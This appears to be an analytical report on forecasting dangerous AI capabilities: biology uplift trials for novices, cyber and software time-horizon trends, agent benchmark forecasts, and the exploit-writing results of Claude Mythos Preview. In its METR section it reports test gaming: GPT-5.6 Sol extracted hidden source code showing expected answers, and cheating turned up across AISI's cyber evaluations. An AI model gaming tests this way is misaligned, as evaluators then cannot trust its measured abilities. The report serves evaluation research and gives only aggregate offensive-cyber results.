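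The ranking of the groups is uncertain too. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. None of the differences they tested between groups was significant at the 5% level, and there were only 17 virologists.

After learning the results, 65 of the respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

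A clear positive result in a later trial would raise the second panel's median estimate of the outbreak risk. The estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of those using the internet alone, and to 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. In the earlier survey, the estimate was 1.5% if a model scored high on the virology test. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, but the comparison again suggests that the first panel expected a high test score to matter a great deal in practice.

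### Why expert answers did not make expert novices

Biology novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with help from models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. That was above the experts' average but only about half what the latest models score alone. The comparison is loose, because the latest models are probably stronger than the ones the novices used. Still, it suggests that people can fail to use much of a model's ability even when they only have to choose an answer, without doing any laboratory work.

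Hong and colleagues think the wording of benchmarks may be part of the reason. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. For example, most of the 279 questions counted by the *Beam Model Technical Report* come with an image, but 40% of the participants in the trial's model group never uploaded one.

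Using models more did not help participants succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Participants in the model group also became less convinced over time that models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because demonstrations teach manual skills better than text does.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models also often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, investigated how much these errors mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) uses participants' conversations and notebooks to reconstruct what happened in the DNA task.

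That task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 members of the model group had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (about 21%) completed the task. This made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the proper comparison, 41% of the people who could have succeeded did so.

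The 41% is an upper estimate of how well the group could do the manual work, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful. The recount covers only the model group, so it can't show how much more often that group would have beaten the internet group if the models had given better advice. The recount does weaken the claim that only a lack of physical skill held novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same errors and cope better with poor prompts. SecureBio built the virology test and so has a stake in its relevance, but a new trial can check this prediction.

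*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on laboratory inexperience as a protection. It says the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. One trial result supports this argument, because 55% of the internet group grew cells without a mentor, though the task was supposed to depend on skills learned from one. But few participants completed all three tasks, so ease at one step doesn't establish that the whole route is easy.

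### Studies that found more help

Other research has found much larger benefits, especially for written work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

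An odds ratio can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the model group did. If 50% of the internet group did, the figure for the model group would be about 82%, only 1.6 times the internet group's share. The effect is considerable in either case.

The UK AI Security Institute also reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the trial, by contrast, heavier use made no clear difference. The institute gives no success rates for its studies and does not say how people without a model did. Keener participants may also have both used the model more and worked harder, so the link between use and success does not show that the model caused the success.

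Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology tasks that need only a computer. Novices with access to models outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, across eight sets of tasks. It suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

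These results are compatible with the trial because the studies measured different things:

| Study | Users | Outcome | Effect of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Completing three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a feasible plan | 4.7 times the odds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy |

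A language model can write most of a plan itself, so a novice who copies its answer may get a good mark. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out every step, and one mistake can ruin the result. The Virology Capabilities Test is much more like the written task than the laboratory work, so it would probably predict marks on written plans better than laboratory results.

How much a model helps also depends on who uses it. Someone with a biology degree can spot bad advice and already has some manual skill, but may need less help. Hindustan Times reports that PhD-level experts using Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. All of the plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. This evidence covers newer models, but it concerns written plans and not laboratory work.

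Laboratory robots could make the novice's manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. The wet-lab trial measured how well people can follow a model's advice by hand, so it gives little information about cases where a robot does the physical work.

Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from models that are more than a year old. Developers released four new frontier models with better biological skills during the six months Active Site took to publish its results.

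### Predicting uplift from cheaper tests

If every trial is out of date when it appears, developers need a way to reuse old trials for new models. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting uplift, the improvement that an AI system gives its users, from benchmark scores. They define it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

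They would then fit a regression to data from models that have been through trials:

U ≈ β₁ · BM₁ + β₂ · BM₂ + … + βₙ · BMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β measures how much uplift changes when that score rises. Once the β values are known, a developer could estimate a new model's uplift in an afternoon, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate passed a danger threshold. The regression would also show which benchmarks predict uplift, since those that don't would get a β near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues are in effect asking for criterion validity, which dangerous-capability benchmarks usually lack.

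They have not fitted the regression, and their review of past studies shows why that would be difficult. It lists nine evaluations of harmful uplift, of which only five report a ratio and only one released its data. The tasks range from planning an attack to answering research questions. No study gives ratios for more than three models. With three models, a line fitted to one benchmark can look informative even if the benchmark doesn't matter, and an equation with two benchmarks and a constant term fits perfectly whether or not they matter.

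The trials' measurements of uplift are also noisy, which limits how precisely a regression can predict it. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that people with AI scored 2.1 times as high as people without it at drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later Anthropic study of the same kind of task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model, which wasn't significantly different from no uplift.

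The wet-lab trial shows how severe this limit could be. Its interval for the main outcome implies a standard error of about 0.61 in the logarithm of the uplift ratio. Suppose that true uplift varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale, so that a typical model is about 35% above or below the average. If each model had its own trial of that size, the highest correlation one could expect between uplift and a perfect benchmark would be

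0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.61²) ≈ 0.44

That result might lead a developer to wrongly discard the benchmark. For growing cells, where more than half of participants succeeded, the standard error was only about 0.13, and the same calculation gives 0.92. Researchers who want to validate a benchmark should therefore choose tasks that a fair number of people can complete, but such tasks are less like the rare, difficult achievement that worries biosecurity experts.

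Active Site's trial can't supply a clean data point for the regression because its result can't be matched with any one model's benchmark scores. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and two new models became available during the study. To fit the regression, researchers would have to assign each group a single model and include weak models as well as strong ones so that the scores vary.

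Testing twenty models with 77 people each, on the same schedule, would take about 240,000 hours of participants' time, not including a group without AI. Shorter tasks would reduce this. But researchers would need to repeat some trials as people become better at using AI, since a β estimated from novices in 2025 may be wrong for novices in 2027. And because strong models tend to score well on everything, researchers might be unable to tell, even with 20 models, whether the virology test predicts uplift better than a general capability score.

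The ratio U is hard to use for the most worrying capabilities because it is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues would reasonably treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but a regression can't use an infinite value. Researchers could instead predict the difference between the two success rates. But if nobody succeeds in either group, the trial still can't show which models came close.

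Finally, trials have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and a benchmark that predicts uplift on the substitute might not predict it on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating how similar tasks are, then checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on similar ones. Their suggested standards for an acceptable substitute are modest. Under one, the substitute must explain more than 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks. Under another, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6%. With the values assumed in their worked example, even a completely dissimilar substitute would have a 68% chance of passing the second standard. They present these values as illustrations, and real ones would have to come from many pairs of trials that nobody has run yet.

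## Cyber time horizons and the trend that two models exceeded

Hacking skill is easier to test than laboratory skill because a model can attempt a hacking task by itself and a program can check whether it succeeded. Evaluators can give the same tasks to successive models, plot the results, and extend the trend to models that don't exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked such a trend for cyber tasks, and in April 2026 two new models were well above it.

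### From task times to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure that AISI uses. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

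To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

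Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are simply *h* divided by *t*. A model with a horizon of four hours then has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, which is an 80% chance, and odds of 1 to 2 on an eight-hour task, which is a 33% chance. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. For other slopes,

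80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a β of 0.6, the same model's 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

To find a doubling time, evaluators plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + m / D

Here *m* is the number of months since a starting date, *a* sets the height of the line, and *D* is the doubling time. After *m* months on the trend, the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(m/D).

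### Two estimates and two exceptions

AISI's cyber tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the 80% horizon as its main measure, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under those conditions.

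In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. New models probably explain only part of the change, because the two estimates cover different periods. AISI described the earlier trend as running from early 2023, while the later estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

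Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, about seven months before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Starting from 16 minutes, the two trends give

16 · 2^(7/8) ≈ 29 minutes

16 · 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 45 minutes

This is a simplification, because a fitted line need not pass exactly through Sonnet 4.5's result. But both new models substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, puts the frontier time horizon at roughly two hours with the same token limit. Going from 16 minutes to two hours in seven months would mean doubling every 2.4 months, but the comparison is rough because the later analysis used a somewhat different fitting method.

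AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. This gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and even the shortest leads to a time horizon of only 52 minutes after seven months. The estimate was consistent across the existing models, but the next two still exceeded the trend.

AISI leaves open whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The models can't settle this because they arrived in the same month and so provide only one point in time. AISI also says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It made the February estimate internally, then published it alongside the results that exceeded it. The assumption that the trend would continue failed, but AISI had not endorsed it.

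Trends like these also take a long time to tell apart. The slower and faster trends differ by a factor of about 1.5 after seven months, and by a factor of two only after more than 11 months. A single model's estimate is often less precise than that.

Another group found similar growth in hacking ability before the two new models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals. Lyptus estimated that this ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

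### Running out of tasks to fail

AISI could not say how far above the trend the two models were, because the models rarely failed even the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

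A logistic curve locates a horizon by finding where success starts to fall. If a model still succeeds on nearly all of the longest tasks, it is hard to tell from the data whether its horizon is slightly longer than those tasks or much longer. The reverse problem occurs when every model scores zero on a benchmark, because the scores can't show how far the models are from succeeding.

Six tasks would be a small sample even if they were perfectly chosen. A model that can solve only 61% of cyber tasks that take a person eight hours or more would still have a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Solving all six therefore doesn't show with 95% confidence that a model could solve 80% of such tasks.

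The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few human timings for the six longest. METR estimates that 80% of expert guesses for its own suite fall within a factor of four of the true length. If AISI's guesses are about as good, a task listed at eight hours could easily take two. METR adds that when task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimated, which would make the best models' horizons look longer than they are.

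### Token limits and new checkpoints

AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what new models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so the price would deter few attackers.

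The limit affects long tasks most. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. When a model with a fixed token budget fails a long task, it may simply have run out of tokens.

For one recent model, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The same increase lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure warrants caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task that AISI reported for the suite in May.

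The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubled every eight months at the lower budget, a 60% steeper trend would double it every five months. Using the same limit for every model makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it hides a growing part of what newer models can do.

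AISI could not remove the token limit, because without one the models it tested succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate time horizons. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that raising token budgets beyond the usual levels produced large gains on cyber tasks and difficult mathematics, but much smaller ones on a health benchmark and two software benchmarks. An adjustment that works for cyber tasks could therefore be wrong for another capability.

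A change to the model itself can also overturn an estimate, even if its name stays the same. AISI has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must complete a long attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for an early checkpoint of the model. In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint and for GPT-5.5:

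| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck, since a difference of three or more successes between two sets of ten attempts would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is more informative because no model had completed that range before. Anyone relying on the first report would have thought Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but a newer version did within weeks.

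Both ranges are easier than real targets. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

### The same limits in METR's software tasks

METR's suite of software tasks has more data behind it than AISI's cyber suite, but its trend depends heavily on where one starts. In January 2026, METR published these doubling times for the 50% horizon. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate:

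| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A forecaster who fits the trend to data from 2024 onward expects almost five times as much growth in the next year as one who fits it to data from 2019 onward. The later start reflects recent methods better, but it leaves fewer models to fit. The data don't show which start year will better predict the next model.

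The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. When METR added, removed and revised tasks, the estimate fell to 131 days, partly because the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new suite. METR had timed people on only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

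Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, they used a flexible curve, which fitted the data better. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take half an hour. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

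METR's estimates put GPT-4 at about four minutes, within that flat stretch, and by early 2025 the best models had passed an hour. Some of that rapid growth may be due to an easy stretch of the scale rather than faster progress. The same could be true of AISI's 16-minute figure, but we can't assume so without a similar analysis of cyber tasks.

METR reached the top of its task suite at about the same time as AISI. It estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about seven hours. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this could only raise the model's measured success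 rate. The estimate fell because the model's few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. For example, METR found that the model had extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

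One response is to leave out the unreliable results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software business, fits its trend only to models with horizons of 16 hours or less and calls the result an extrapolation rather than a forecast. This cutoff excludes bad measurements, but also any model capable enough to show that the trend has accelerated.

METR has since changed its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend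 fitted to tasks that a program can score would not have predicted that result.

### Forecasts for three agent benchmarks

AISI and METR mainly describe past growth. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores for specific dates, using a method they chose by backtesting six. Two of the six predict a benchmark score directly, one from training computation and one from release date. The other four, like observational scaling laws, first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either PC-1, a general capability score extracted from several benchmarks, or a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers.

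For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the best models in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors across six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Intermediate step | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
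| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting from release date through PC-1 worked best in the backtest, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings for their forecasts because almost every leading model has one. The backtest is limited evidence for those forecasts because some of its test periods lasted only two months and none of its six benchmarks tested agents.

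Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly reported agents, because elicitation made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified problems with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public agent |
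| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The higher forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high, which is within the typical error in the backtest. The best score was about 75% in August 2025, according to a comment under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

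The forecast for simple agents was probably much too low. It implied that the best agents would still be 33 points ahead of them in January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found that this gap had peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and that its latest tests showed signs of the gap closing. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might underestimate progress, because their method didn't account for models that use more computation while answering.

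OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems properly would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. The forecast was close to the reported score, but by then the score was a poor measure of how well models could repair software.

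A fair check of the Cybench forecast for simple agents would need to use the original limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Otherwise, a high score might reflect a larger budget rather than a faster trend, as it did in AISI's tests.

RE-Bench is also hard to score, because METR's published results record only whether a model passed each task. The results still show how quickly performance can change around a forecast date. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25% of its attempts on average, and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, passed 97%. No smooth curve through January 2026 would describe both models well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

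The forecasts of when models would reach a given level were much less precise. For RE-Bench, the central estimate for matching the experts was December 2026. The 95% interval spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033, which would make it hard for a laboratory to plan its safeguards around the forecast.

### What a trend can date

A time horizon describes average success on tasks like those in the test, but success on individual tasks can be far from that average. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew the horizon still couldn't have predicted which group a particular dangerous task would fall into. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their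 predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The average also applies only to similar work. METR found that horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. It estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A trend in software or hacking therefore doesn't predict when a capability that depends on other skills will emerge, even if horizons in both areas grow equally fast.

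"The Last Ones" shows how far off a forecast date can be, even within a single field. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, which is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, or 6.2 doublings. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, models would reach 20 hours in early 2028, or in late 2029 if it doubled every eight months. But Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026.

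The comparison is biased against the trend. The trend concerns 80% success with 2.5 million tokens on short, separate tasks, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of attempts with up to 100 million tokens on one long task. If β is 1, lowering the success rate from 80% to 30% is enough to move the faster trend's forecast for 20-hour tasks more than a year earlier, to about December 2026.

The trend shouldn't be relied on as a warning, because an attacker can choose a larger budget and doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. To predict when such an attack will become possible, a laboratory has to decide which success rate and budget would make it dangerous, and that choice can move the date by years.

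A trend is more useful for planning the tests themselves. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon will last less than ten months, so evaluators should start building its replacement now. That advice holds even if the doubling time is somewhat wrong. AISI's conclusion is similarly limited. It says that task lengths have been doubling over months rather than years, and that its evidence can't be used to predict when AI will reach any particular threshold. Mythos Preview could also find and exploit software flaws on its own, and neither of AISI's trends had predicted when a model would be able to do that.

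## Exploit development in Claude Mythos Preview

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program should prevent, such as running the attacker's code. Writing an exploit is a different skill from finding the flaw. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in a test based on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

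The March statement described Opus 4.6 and was not a forecast, but readers could easily have taken it as a description of the best models in existence. Read that way, it may already have been out of date, because Anthropic's staff got access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February (*System Card*, 2026).

Carlini and colleagues also write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to develop exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this claim. If it is true, the case is a good test of how well general progress can be used to predict a specific dangerous skill, because Anthropic did not set out to produce that skill.

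### What the 181 exploits measure

The Firefox test starts from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of the browser. The model gets five attempts at each group, 250 in all, and earns full marks for running its own code and half marks for partial control. If the 181 exploits came from those 250 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time, and it gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

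Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crashes it started from. The 181 successes are therefore good evidence that the model is reliable, but weaker evidence that it can exploit many kinds of flaw. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview was still well ahead of older models. It exploited four different flaws across the two versions of the test, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

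*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparing 1% with 72% is misleading because the test left out critical browser defences. The test did leave out the process sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do after it takes over part of the browser. So the 72% isn't the chance of a successful attack on someone using Firefox. The omission matters less for comparing the two models, since both had the easier target.

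Another in-house test used programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks open-source software for flaws. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top tier on ten fully patched programs.

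### Which tests existed beforehand

Anthropic already had several cyber benchmarks, but Mythos Preview had saturated most of them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show how strong it was. It solved each of 35 Cybench challenges in all ten attempts.

CyberGym is larger, with 1,507 tasks, but a model only has to reproduce a known flaw in each, usually by making a program crash. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Someone who saw only those two scores would have expected a moderate improvement.

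*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) lists eleven earlier cybersecurity benchmarks for AI agents. Four include exploitation, with at most 200 tasks each, and mostly use artificial challenges or ordinary applications. The other seven test related skills, such as repairing flaws or writing secure code. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model.

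Anthropic and its partners had published a trend for one kind of exploitation, stealing funds from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). In 2025, they reported that the total simulated funds models stole on their new benchmark, SCONE-bench, was doubling every 1.1 months, and said they expected the growth to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues now put the doubling time at 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Over the four and a half months from that model to Mythos Preview, the total would grow about 17-fold at the old rate and about 86-fold at the new one, so extending the old trend would have given an estimate too low by a factor of five. This comparison is rough because the updated test uses only twelve contracts, all exploited in 2026.

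Anthropic therefore had evidence in 2025 that models were rapidly getting better at exploiting smart contracts, yet Opus 4.6 still failed in almost every attempt to exploit Firefox. A forecaster who treated exploitation as a single capability would have been badly wrong about either smart contracts or Firefox.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Researchers published two harder public benchmarks in May 2026. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with its normal defences switched on. They divided exploitation into 16 steps and grouped these into five tiers. A program checks each step, and each model has three attempts of up to 300 turns per flaw. These are the numbers of flaws on which some of the models reached each of the upper four tiers:

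| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside V8's sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts only attempts that ran code, which the previous column also includes. When the test software added automatic reminders, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws. Its combined total with and without reminders was 21 flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it used OpenAI's coding software.

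The paper's panel does not include Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues report only that Claude models before Opus 4.6 made no progress inside the sandbox. The best available substitute is Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model of the same generation.

Wang and colleagues did test Opus 4.6. ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real flaws, and its main results allow two hours per task with standard defences switched off:

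| Target | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 12 | 107 |
| V8 | 185 | 2 | 38 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 898 | 15 | 157 |

Switching on the defences reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero. Some of the tasks are impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers privately estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks.

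The jump looks smaller when OpenAI's models are included. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, and its successor, GPT-5.5, solved 120, including 22 in the Linux kernel, where it did better than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 but only three times as many as GPT-5.4, so part of the apparent jump comes from comparing Anthropic's models only with one another.

Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so its low score may reflect how long it kept trying more than its ability.

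Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. The ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts from its benchmark, which makes errors less likely, but no independent team has repeated the Mythos Preview runs.

### What a later benchmark can show

The capability itself had been defined before Mythos Preview. Security researchers had studied exploitation for decades, earlier benchmarks included it, and Anthropic had described Opus 4.6's weakness at it in March. A post hoc definition, settled on after seeing what models can do, would have been a more serious problem, because no earlier statement about the capability could have been right or wrong.

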